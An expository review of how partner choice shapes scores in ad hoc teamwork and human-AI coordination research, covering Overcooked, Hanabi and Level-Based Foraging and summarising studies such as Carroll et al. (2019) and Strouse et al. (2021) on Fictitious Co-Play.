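# Partner dependence in ad hoc teamwork and human-AI coordination scores

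## How a team score depends on the partner

Ad hoc teamwork is the research problem of building an AI agent that can cooperate with competent but unfamiliar teammates without any prior agreement. The problem arises when robots from different manufacturers share a warehouse, or when a software assistant is paired with a person it has never worked with. Researchers mostly study it in small cooperative games where the team earns a shared reward, called the team return. Three common ones are a kitchen game based on the video game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi, and a grid game called Level-Based Foraging.

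*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the problem. The agent has had no chance to agree on roles or train with its teammates beforehand. It cannot control how they behave, although its own actions may influence them. All teammates share an objective, even if some also have private aims that do not conflict with it.

The shared reward makes it hard to evaluate individual agents, because a team's return does not divide cleanly into each member's contribution. The same agent can therefore score very well with one partner and very poorly with another.

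### A score with two arguments

Call the agent under evaluation the ego agent, $e$, and its partner $p$. Each follows a policy, a rule that maps what the agent has seen so far to its next action. The expected team return of the pair is

$$J(e,p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at time step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over chance in the game and in both policies. With several partners, the score becomes a weighted average:

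$$S(e)=\sum_{p\in P} w_p\,J(e,p),\qquad \sum_{p\in P} w_p=1.$$

The partner set is the collection $P$ together with the weights $w_p$. *JaxAHT* (2026), which introduces a software library for this research, gives the same formula as an expectation over held-out partners, which are partners absent from the ego agent's training. It follows common practice and weights them equally, so the score is a plain mean.

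Weighting all partners equally is still a choice of weights, and that choice can decide which of two agents scores higher. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give a useful toy game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they both pull the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Let agent A always pull the 0.9 lever, and let agent B pick at random among the other nine. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the partners always pull the 0.9 lever, while the rest each stick to one of the other nine, spread evenly across them. On average, agent A scores $0.9w$ and agent B scores $(1-w)/9$.

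The two lines cross at $w = 1/9.1$, or about 0.11. If one partner in ten favours the 0.9 lever, B scores higher, by 0.100 to 0.090. If one in eight does, A scores higher, by about 0.113 to 0.097. The agents are the same in both comparisons, so we can't say which cooperates better without specifying the partners and how much each counts.

### Why a partner's mistake hurts

Scores in competitive games also depend on the other player, but an opponent's mistakes tend to help rather than hurt. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show this with two small game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In both, an AI agent moves left or right, then a human moves left or right, and the two moves determine the payoff.

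The first tree is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent plans for the human's best reply and goes right, where that reply would leave the agent with 3 points. The human makes a mistake instead, and the agent gets 7.

In the second tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent again assumes the human will choose well, which here means choosing the branch that gives both players 8, so it goes left. The human blunders again, and both receive 1, the worst payoff available.

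The payoff the agent expected was the minimum it could get in the first game but the maximum in the second. When an agent plans for the best joint outcome, a partner who departs from the plan can at best match the expected payoff.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) draw the same contrast in *The Hanabi Challenge* using equilibria, which are combinations of policies from which no single player gains by deviating. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies are interchangeable, so a player can learn any one of them and have a worst-case guarantee against every opponent. Hanabi offers no such guarantee, and a policy's value "depends critically on the policies used by its teammates".

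This is why self-play, the training of an agent with copies of itself, works well for chess and Go but unreliably for teams. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest score $J$. When several incompatible pairs reach the same score, chance determines which one it finds, and nothing in the objective favours the one a stranger would pick. The agents end up with a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of acting that works only if the partner follows it too.

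In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) built a signalling game that isolates the effect. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, A to D. Bob sees the action and guesses the number, scoring 1 point if he is right and minus 1 if he is wrong. Either player can quit a round for 0 points. One pair trained together might settle on A, B, C, D for 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might settle on A, C, B, D. Each pair earns a perfect 16.

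If the first Alice plays with the second Bob, they agree about 1 and 4 but misread each other on 2 and 3. If Bob keeps to his old code, their expected score is zero, the same as if he bailed out every time. Both players were flawless with their original partners, and neither has become worse at the game. Bob could recover, because he learns the true number after each round and could work out the new code as he plays. Ad hoc teamwork tests, in large part, whether an agent can do this.

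The best response to a partner $p$ is the policy $\pi$ that maximises the return $J(\pi,p)$. For the first Alice, it is the Bob who decodes A, B, C, D. In larger games, researchers cannot compute best responses exactly, so they approximate them by training an agent with the partner. A low team return may be due to a poor ego agent or a weak partner, so some evaluations report normalised return, which divides the ego agent's return by the best response's return with the same partner.

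### The procedure that defined the field

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, issued the challenge that gave ad hoc teamwork its name and specified how to compare two candidates, $a_0$ and $a_1$. Their procedure needs a domain $D$ from which to draw tasks, a pool $A$ of potential teammates, and a score $s(B,d)$ for a team $B$ on a task $d$. It also needs a minimum standard, $s_{min}$. An agent in the pool counts as competent if it belongs to some team from the pool whose expected score reaches that minimum. The comparison then runs as a loop:

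1. Draw a task $d$ from $D$.
2. Draw at random a team $B$ of two or more agents from $A$ whose expected score on $d$ is at least $s_{min}$.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put $a_0$ in the empty place, run the task, and add the score to $a_0$'s total. Do the same with $a_1$, using the same task and the same remaining teammates.
5. Repeat, and compare the totals.

The second step keeps candidates from being penalized unfairly, since a team that could never do the job would lower the score of anyone who joined it. The fourth step makes the comparison fair by having both candidates fill the same gap in the same team, so neither can win by being assigned easier teammates. Later practice does not always preserve this fairness.

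In Hanabi with three to five players, if several seats go to different agents from a pool, those agents may fail to work with one another through no fault of the newcomer. For their proposed ad hoc test, Bard and colleagues therefore recommend filling all the other seats with copies of one agent. Stone and colleagues instead admit only teams that already work.

If $a_0$ finishes with the higher total, it counts as the better ad hoc team player in domain $D$ and "over the set of possible teammates A". Stone and colleagues acknowledged that the result depends on both $A$ and $D$, and they treated the breadth of each as a way to set the difficulty. At one extreme, $A$ may be infinite and limited only by a bound on the teammates, such as a top speed of two metres per second. At the other extreme, in an example they discuss at length, an expert and a novice take turns pulling the arms of a slot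 machine, and the expert knows that the novice always pulls the arm with the best average so far. An agent that is optimal with that novice could still be useless in a different domain, such as football.

The procedure also leaves the weights partly implicit. Drawing at random gives every eligible team some chance of selection, so the make-up of the pool sets the weights. If a pool contains forty near-copies of one strategy and a single example of another, the first will dominate the totals, whether or not anyone intended it.

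Researchers still use this procedure, as Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) did in *RecBayes*. They first ran an original team, then replaced a random member with the agent under test, counting the steps the team took to finish. Each team followed one of three hand-written strategies, the simplest of which sends each agent to the nearest target regardless of obstacles. The agent under test had met all these teams before and only had to recognise which one it had joined. This is a legitimate form of ad hoc teamwork, but a good result gives no evidence of how the agent would perform with unfamiliar kinds of teammates.

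More formal treatments also depend on a chosen set of partners. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, describe each teammate by a type, in effect the program that governs its behaviour. They score an agent on flexibility, the average probability that it completes the task, and on efficiency, which relates its payoff to the time it took. Both are averages over a set of type distributions that the evaluator supplies and the agent does not know, so neither score is defined without that set.

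### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Much of the literature on Overcooked and Hanabi studies what looks like the same problem under the name zero-shot coordination, which loosely means cooperating with a new partner at first meeting. Ni and colleagues use the term roughly that way. Mirsky and colleagues classify it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives identical rewards.

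Zero-shot coordination in the strict sense involves a narrower set of partners. Hu and colleagues imagined several designers who must build agents separately and can agree only on a learning algorithm. Each trains an agent with that algorithm, and then the agents meet. The ego agent's partners therefore come from independent training runs of the same algorithm. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) also distinguish this from ad hoc teamwork, in which teammates may come from any training method. Hu and colleagues add that work on ad hoc teamwork usually lets the agent learn about its teammates during play, whereas pure zero-shot coordination allows no time to update a policy fixed in training.

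The lever game shows how much the two problems can differ. The nine 1-point levers have no labels, so designers who have never met cannot agree on one of them. If both their agents choose among the nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the right choice in zero-shot coordination because it is the only one with its payoff, so both agents can find it independently. Self-play would never choose it, since a pair trained together can always do better by settling on a 1-point lever.

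For comparison, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) work out the ad hoc answer in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. An agent trained as a best response to a population of self-play agents would randomise over the nine. The two agents being compared are A and B from the earlier calculation, and each is optimal for its own partner set.

The procedure of Stone and colleagues tests two candidates with the same teammates. When two algorithms are scored on zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, each is paired with partners that it produced, so a difference between their scores reflects both how well the agents cooperate and how easy their partners are to cooperate with. This combined measure is what a designer needs if they can persuade everyone to adopt one algorithm, but not if their agent must work with whatever partners it meets.

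Even the strict definition leaves some doubt about what designers may agree on in advance. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an optimal algorithm for a formal version of the problem may need an arbitrary rule for breaking ties between equally good policies. Sharing such a rule in advance is what the setting was supposed to exclude. They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds.

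Dizdarević and colleagues call the choice of test-time partners a central issue in evaluating ad hoc coordination. They say evaluators can either choose diverse partners, so that the set favours no particular agent, or choose partners who matter in their own right, most obviously human players.

### The three test games

**Overcooked.** Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the commercial game for two players. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Scores usually cover an episode of 400 steps, so a return of 200 means ten soups. There is no known formula for the maximum. Five kitchen layouts have become standard:

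| Layout | What it demands of a pair |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving in a small shared space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Taking the jobs that suit one's own side of the kitchen |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling between opposite corners without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Planning jointly, since neither player can serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it |

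The layouts differ in how much a bad partner can lower the score. In Forced Coordination, a partner who does nothing reduces it to zero. In Cramped Room, Carroll and colleagues roughly estimate that one person working alone could earn about 220 points over some 1,200 steps. Part of an Overcooked score can therefore reflect individual competence more than coordination. Carroll and colleagues raise the same doubt about the successes of mixed human and AI teams in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which may be due to the AI's individual skill. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) cites recent analyses arguing that standard benchmarks confuse coordination with other difficulties. It points to variants of a newer version, OvercookedV2, that add hidden information and randomness, which makes adapting to the partner more necessary.

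**Hanabi.** This is a card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand, and costs one of eight tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token, as does completing a stack. Three wrong plays end the game. The maximum score is 25, one point for each card in the stacks, although some shuffles of the deck make it unreachable.

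Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to state the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore use conventions to make hints convey more than their literal content. One agent that Bard and colleagues trained used colour hints to signal that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. In their two-player tests, the agents scored 20 or more when paired with themselves but far less when paired with one another, and some scored almost nothing with any other agent.

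Hanabi studies differ in how they score failed games, which complicates comparisons between them. Under the published rules, a team that makes three wrong plays gets zero, and Bard and colleagues score it that way. When Hu and colleagues tested agents with people, they let such teams keep the points they had. The choice hardly affects scores for well-matched pairs, who seldom make three wrong plays, but it can greatly affect scores for strangers.

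**Level-Based Foraging.** Agents move around a grid and collect food. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents can pick up an item if the levels of those loading it add up to at least the item's level (*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, 2020). Two level-1 agents can each pick up a level-1 item alone, but to pick up a level-2 item they must both stand next to it and load it together.

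The game is not always fully cooperative. In the version described in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each agent that helps with an item receives

$$r_i=\frac{\text{food level}\times\text{agent } i\text{'s level}}{\text{sum of all food levels}\times\text{sum of the loading agents' levels}},$$

so agents can compete for the small items. One variant removes the competition by setting each item's level equal to the sum of all the agents' levels, which means that nobody eats unless everybody loads. The scale of the returns also varies with the implementation. Under the formula above, the rewards for clearing the grid add up to 1 across the team, while the maximum return in the version used by *JaxAHT* is 0.5.

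Conventions in this game are about which food item to approach first. Some of the hand-written partners in *JaxAHT* visit the food in a fixed order, some act greedily, and others wait for their partner. When every item needs two agents, an ego agent that always goes to the nearest item can wait there indefinitely while a fixed-order partner waits at another.

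## What the first Overcooked studies found with different partners

Arguments about which partners a cooperative agent should be paired with usually cite two Overcooked studies. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play did much worse with a model of a person than with themselves, and that training with such a model made up a good part of the difference. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues then got better results with real people, using an agent that had never trained on human play.

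Researchers still use work from both studies. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) takes its human games from Carroll and colleagues, and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) lists the method of Strouse and colleagues among its baselines.

### A partner cloned from about sixteen games

Training an agent takes millions of time steps, far more than any person would play, so Carroll and colleagues built a model to play the human part. They recorded pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, playing each of the five layouts for about 1,200 steps. After discarding short and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 games per layout.

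Carroll and colleagues turned these games into models by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded actions. The model receives 64 hand-picked features of the kitchen, such as where the nearest onion is, and outputs a probability for each of the six possible actions. For each layout, they split the games at random into two groups and cloned one model from each. They used the first model, called BC, to train agents. They kept the second for evaluation as a human proxy, a model built from human play that stands in for people in a test.

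The split keeps an agent from being tested with the same model whose quirks it learned in training. This safeguard is limited because both models drew on the same pool of players and used the same features and learning method. Carroll and colleagues thought BC was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person.

Carroll and colleagues made some of the choices by eye, and many later scores depend on this procedure. They trained five versions of each model and picked a pair in which the proxy scored slightly higher than BC, reasoning that a copy should play a little worse than the person it copies. The models also tended to get stuck walking into each other, so a fixed rule makes them take random actions after three steps in one place.

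When paired with themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but clearly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Even models with respectable scores can play in a narrow range of ways. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared games played by cloned models with the original human games in three layouts, measuring each player's share of deliveries and onion placements, and found that people divided the work in ways the models never did.

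There is also little data. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* splits the same games 70/30, which leaves five games per layout for the test model, except in Forced Coordination, where it leaves three.

### How far scores fell with the proxy

Carroll and colleagues trained their main agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error in small steps. What differed was the training partner:

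- **Self-play.** The agent trained with copies of itself.
- **Population-based training.** Three agents trained in every pairing. At intervals, a copy of the best agent with slightly altered training settings replaced the worst.
- **Human-aware training.** The agent trained with BC. In most layouts it began in self-play and moved over to BC gradually, because agents that started with a competent BC often let it earn all the reward and never learned to play well.

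They also tested BC as an ego agent, to see how well imitation alone would perform. Finally, they trained a "gold standard" agent with the same proxy it would be tested with. That advantage would be unfair in a competing method, but it makes the agent an estimate of the best response to the proxy.

The gold standard shows how much of a self-play agent's drop in score comes from having a weaker partner. Write $e$ for the ego agent, $h$ for the proxy and $g$ for the gold standard. The drop then splits in two:

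$$J(e,e)-J(e,h)=\underbrace{\big[J(e,e)-J(g,h)\big]}_{\text{weaker partner}}+\underbrace{\big[J(g,h)-J(e,h)\big]}_{\text{poor fit}}$$

The gold standard earned less with the proxy than self-play agents earned with themselves, so the proxy limited its partners' scores. The agents' training also mattered, since the self-play and population-trained agents scored well below the gold standard and struggled even to match the imitation agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents and came closer to the gold standard.

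Watching the games suggested why. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited there for a soup to be delivered while their partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually expected players to circle in one direction for each part of the task, and collided with partners who went the other way. The human-aware agent used both pots and, when carrying onions, tended to take whichever route its partner had left free.

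Carroll and colleagues found similar results with planning algorithms on two layouts. A planner that computed a near-optimal joint plan and recomputed it after every move did very well with itself but badly with the proxy, which moved much more slowly than the plan assumed. A planner with an exact copy of the proxy did well. However, a planner that used BC to predict the proxy often did terribly. The BC model and the proxy were cloned from the same group of players, but they differed enough to cause this failure, and because both players acted deterministically, they could repeat the same loop for the rest of the game.

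Carroll and colleagues plotted their returns by layout without tabulating them. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, later ran browser versions of the population-trained and human-aware agents and printed the averages, in soups delivered:

| Layout | Population-trained agent with itself | Human-aware agent with itself | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
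| Cramped Room | 4.93 | 4.83 | 3.75 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 4.33 | 2.95 | 2.58 |
| Coordination Ring | 3.04 | 2.81 | 2.29 |
| Forced Coordination | 4.30 | 2.06 | 1.44 |
| Counter Circuit | 3.99 | 2.20 | 1.17 |

The population-trained agent scores about a quarter lower with the human-aware agent than with itself in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and about 70% lower in Counter Circuit. When each agent is paired with itself, the population-trained agent scores higher than the human-aware agent in all five kitchens, but it did worse when Carroll and colleagues tested both with people.

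In the same experiments, changing the partner reversed a ranking. Sarkar and colleagues paired the population-trained and human-aware agents each with a self-play agent and with CoMeDi, an agent they had trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions. In Asymmetric Advantages, CoMeDi delivered 5.27 soups with the population-trained partner, while the self-play agent delivered 2.51. With the human-aware partner, CoMeDi delivered 2.94 and the self-play agent delivered 4.52. Sarkar and colleagues suspected that the winner's conventions happened to suit the partner in each case. If so, testing with only one of these partners would have made a lucky match look like skill.

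### The same comparison with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and paired each with the self-play, population-trained or human-aware agent. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order. The human-aware agent scored highest in three layouts and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two.

Average scores differed between types of agent by more than chance would be likely to produce (analysis of variance, F(2,224)=6.49, p<.01). In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent beat both the self-play agent (p=.01) and the population-trained one (p<.01). In some layouts, a person paired with the human-aware agent outscored two people playing together.

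This result depends a little on who counts as a partner. Some participants didn't try to cook and spent the game watching the agent or getting in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 such games out of roughly 300. With those games included, the test gives F(2,250)=4.10, and the advantage over self-play just misses significance at p=.06. They report p<.01 for this second test as well, but an F of 4.10 with those degrees of freedom corresponds to about .018. Excluding uncooperative people is defensible if the question is how well an agent helps someone who wants help, but it is still a choice about which partners to include, and here it moved one of the two comparisons across the usual significance threshold.

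The study's reviewers at NeurIPS (2019) raised other doubts. One noted that the error bars in the user study overlapped in all but two layouts, and wanted larger studies. Another asked whether the fixed order of layouts during data collection had let participants carry over learning from one layout to the next.

The gap between the agents was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people adapt to an agent's habits, which the proxy cannot do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents always carried a finished soup right and then down, even when someone was standing in the top right corner. People noticed and kept out of the corner, while a fixed model would go on blocking it. Rigid agents gain the most from this, because people have more to work around. The human-aware agent gains less, and it never learned to use a partner's flexibility, since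 BC has none.

Adaptation is a plausible explanation for the narrower gap, but the study does not isolate its effect. Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the agents people played with differed slightly from those in the simulated results. The human-aware agent also had some advantage with the proxy, which was similar to its training partner. Either difference could have narrowed the gap without anyone adapting.

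If people do adapt, a score with people partly measures their learning, and a fixed proxy will make stubborn but predictable agents look worse than they would be in use. But a person can only partly make up for an agent's failures. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released and found that leaving plates on several counters was enough to stall them, including the human-aware agent, even in Cramped Room. When a person does work around an agent, the team return doesn't measure the extra effort.

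### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues asked whether the human data was necessary at all. They reasoned that a good partner has to cope with unfamiliar conventions and with different levels of skill, and that a pool of artificial partners could supply both. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Nothing ties the runs together, so they can settle on different conventions.
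2. Save each agent at regular intervals and keep three of the saved versions, called checkpoints: the untrained network, the one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This makes 96 partners for the training cost of 32.
3. Freeze all 96, so that they no longer learn.
4. Train a new agent, drawing its partner at random from the pool for each episode.

The last step looks for the policy

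$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{96}\sum_{p\in P}J(\pi,p),$$

which is the best response to the pool as a whole. This is the equal-weights score from the previous section, used as a training target. Because the partners are frozen, any adjusting has to come from the new agent. It has a memory of the episode so far, so it can respond to what its partner has been doing.

Strouse and colleagues compared it with a self-play agent, with population play (32 agents that all train together) and with their own version of the human-aware agent. They rebuilt the game from its published description, with several changes. For instance, each agent saw the kitchen from its own position, and a single agent learned all five layouts. They also had less human data, with five games per layout to split between the training model and the proxy. If their human-aware agent was weaker than the original, this may be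 part of the reason.

### Three sets of held-out partners

Before involving people, Strouse and colleagues tested every agent with three sets of partners it had not trained with: a human proxy; 60 self-play agents that varied in random seed, network design and amount of training; and five untrained agents, which in effect act at random. The main method beat the other three methods with all three sets of partners.

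Strouse and colleagues also tested variants of the method, which show what made it work. The table gives average deliveries over 540 steps, across all five layouts:

| Held-out partners | Full method | Without past checkpoints | With varied network designs | Varied designs, without past checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
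| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without past checkpoints, the ego agent trains only with fully trained experts, and it makes less than half as many deliveries with the proxy. With an untrained partner, it makes almost none. Varying the network designs recovers some of the lost deliveries but adds none when the checkpoints are included.

The size of the pool mattered less. With the proxy, agents trained with the full method delivered 8.4 soups when the pool came from 4 self-play runs, 10.6 with 32 runs and 10.8 with 128. So an agent trained with 12 partners, taken from 4 runs and their checkpoints, did far better than one trained with 32 finished experts.

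The apparent size of the benefit depends on which partners are in the test set. Strouse and colleagues intended the 60 self-play agents as a diverse but skilful group, yet a third of them were untrained and another third half-trained, the same mixture that the full method trains on. If the 20 untrained agents in the group play like those in the untrained set, removing them would raise the full method's average to 12.5 and that of the version without checkpoints to about 9.9. The full method's lead would shrink from 62% to 27%.

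Another problem is that much of the ego agent's high score may reflect individual competence. The bottom row of the table shows that it makes 8.6 deliveries with an untrained partner, averaged over five kitchens, including one where nobody can work alone. An untrained partner contributes almost nothing, so this must be close to what the agent can deliver alone. With the human proxy, it makes only two more deliveries.

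### Scores and preferences from 114 people

For the human study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, another website for online studies. Each person played 20 one-minute episodes with a random sequence of agents and layouts, so the same people could compare different partners. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per episode across all agents. The episodes lasted 300 steps, compared with 400 in the earlier study, so the two studies' raw scores are not comparable.

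With human partners, Fictitious Co-Play again had the highest average score. It beat the human-aware agent (t=7.8), population play (t=8.2) and self-play (t=12.3), all with p<.001, and did at least as well as each of them in every layout. Removing the past checkpoints greatly lowered its score here too.

After every two episodes, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred, and how strongly. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over each alternative, but some of the margins were thin:

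| Fictitious Co-Play preferred to | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.9 | <.001 |
| The version without past checkpoints | 3.0 | .003 |
| Population play | 2.5 | .011 |
| Human-aware agent | 2.0 | .047 |

One agent delivered clearly more soups with people than the human-aware agent did, but participants' preference for it over the human-aware agent was barely detectable. In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts, participants sometimes preferred another agent. Preferences also showed a difference that scores did not. The human-aware agent and population play made about the same number of deliveries with people, but people clearly preferred the human-aware agent (p=.003).

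The recorded games match participants' descriptions. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the person made way. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the other agents in every layout except Forced Coordination, which suggests fewer blockages. It also used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one. Carroll and colleagues had seen the same fault in their self-play agents two years earlier.

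### Human data, or just more situations?

In both studies, the same agent's score varied greatly with its partner. Carroll and colleagues concluded that an agent should learn from human behaviour to cope with this, but Strouse and colleagues got higher scores without training on human data. Their scores were higher even when the partner was a human proxy, where the human-aware agent should have had the advantage.

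Carroll and colleagues had already described a possible explanation for both results. BC acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it takes the ego agent into a wider range of states (arrangements of players and objects in the kitchen). The benefit might come entirely from that variety, whether or not BC resembles a person. They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet it failed in the same way as self-play. Planners also did badly with the proxy, even though they can handle any state.

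The first of these reasons now looks weak. Strouse and colleagues point out that a population of three may well have ended up as near-copies of one strategy. Their own population of 32 did significantly better than self-play, and it matched the human-aware agent on deliveries when paired with people. The planners are better evidence, since a planner has no unfamiliar states and still lost points by planning for a partner that moves optimally. But that experiment covered only two layouts, and its planners had other problems.

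Much of what Strouse and colleagues found fits the rival explanation. The partners that helped most in training were half-trained and untrained agents. These agents are not good models of people, but they often stand still, and the human participants also moved surprisingly little. An agent that trains only with experts never encounters this behavior.

That still doesn't settle the question, because training with a pool of partners changes two things. The ego agent sees more states, and it also learns how to respond to different kinds of partner, such as by taking over the whole job when the other player is idle. Separating the two effects requires exposing the agent to a wider range of states without changing its partners, as Gessler and colleagues later did with self-play agents.

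## The case for scoring with real people

Carroll and colleagues and Strouse and colleagues disagreed about human training data, but both treated play with people as the most important test. Designers intend these agents to work with people, who learn a partner's habits, misread its intentions, get tired, and care how a job is done as well as whether it gets done. No fixed model reproduces all of that, so only play with people measures how well an agent works with them.

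The first premise doesn't hold for every agent. A warehouse robot that works only with other robots doesn't especially need human partners. Where the first premise does hold, the second is easy to support. Sarkar and colleagues compared the play of 25 people with the eight conventions that their agent, CoMeDi, had learned, and found that nobody kept to a single convention throughout.

The third premise is true, but it doesn't show that people are needed to rank agents, because a model can differ from people in many ways and still put agents in the right order. The case for using real people is stronger for evidence that only they can give, such as whether they would want to play with the agent again. That evidence matters if it differs from the team return, and several studies have found that it does.

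### Equal scores, unequal partners

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, paired people with two agents, one that followed hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, the second agent's training was meant to make it excel with teammates it had never met. Each participant played one series of games with each agent, without knowing which was which.

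Siu and colleagues found no statistical difference in score between the two kinds of team, yet participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. They found it unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team had scored well. A non-significant difference does not prove that the scores were equal, but participants had reasons to choose between the agents that the scores did not show.

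Two agents are too few to show how general this is. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) took a wider sample of publicly available Hanabi agents, had every pair play together, and then tested a selection with 241 people. The selection included a bot that picks legal moves at random, so ability varied widely. Even so, the human-AI team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than three other measures: how varied the agent's actions were, its strategic dominance, and how well it teamed with other AI agents.

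The score is a poor guide to what people prefer, which supports asking them directly. But the claim that evaluation requires people is weaker, because the three better predictors describe the agents and need no human players. Researchers could use these predictors to screen agents before recruiting anyone. However, it took 241 people to establish the link between the predictors and people's preferences, and the link has been established only for Hanabi.

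### Who relies on whom

The team return also leaves out how the partners divided the work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, built a measure of this for Overcooked, using a notation from automated planning. Each action $a$ has preconditions, $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, which are facts that must be true before a player can take it, and effects, $\mathrm{add}(a)$, which are facts that it makes true. Two actions by different players, $i$ and $j$, form an interdependence if the earlier one makes the later one possible:

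$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{\,t})\subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}),\qquad i\neq j.$$

For example, one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. This interdependence counts as constructive if the object ends up contributing to the goal, here a delivered soup, and the exchange is not circular. An exchange is circular if the giver later gets the object back in the same state or the receiver has already held it in that state, so passing an onion back and forth does not count.

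Biswas and colleagues tested four agents, all trained with pools of artificial partners. FCP is the Fictitious Co-Play method of Strouse and colleagues. MEP rewards the pool for varied behaviour, HSP includes partners with built-in preferences for particular events in the kitchen, and COLE concentrates on partners that have proved hard to cooperate with. The tests used two layouts, Forced Coordination, where neither player can make a soup alone, and Counter Circuit, where either player can.

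Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students at their university, aged 18 to 31, and used five of them for a pilot. According to the extended version of their paper, each person played 16 one-minute rounds, each with a different trained partner, and answered six questions after every round. The table gives averages across all games with people. "Ignored" is the share of the person's offers, such as an onion left on the counter, that the agent did not take up.

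| Agent | Counter Circuit: return | Constructive hand-overs | Ignored | Forced Coordination: return | Constructive hand-overs | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

Return correlated strongly with hand-overs in Forced Coordination (r=0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r=0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that return is a fair proxy for cooperation only where the task requires cooperation.

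The first half of that conclusion is close to arithmetic, because the high correlation in Forced Coordination mostly reflects the kitchen's layout. The onions and dishes are on one side and the pots and serving area are on the other, so each 20-point soup takes four hand-overs, three for the onions and one for the dish. Dividing the average returns by five points per hand-over gives 11.4, 8.8, 12.1 and 7.1, almost exactly the hand-overs in the table.

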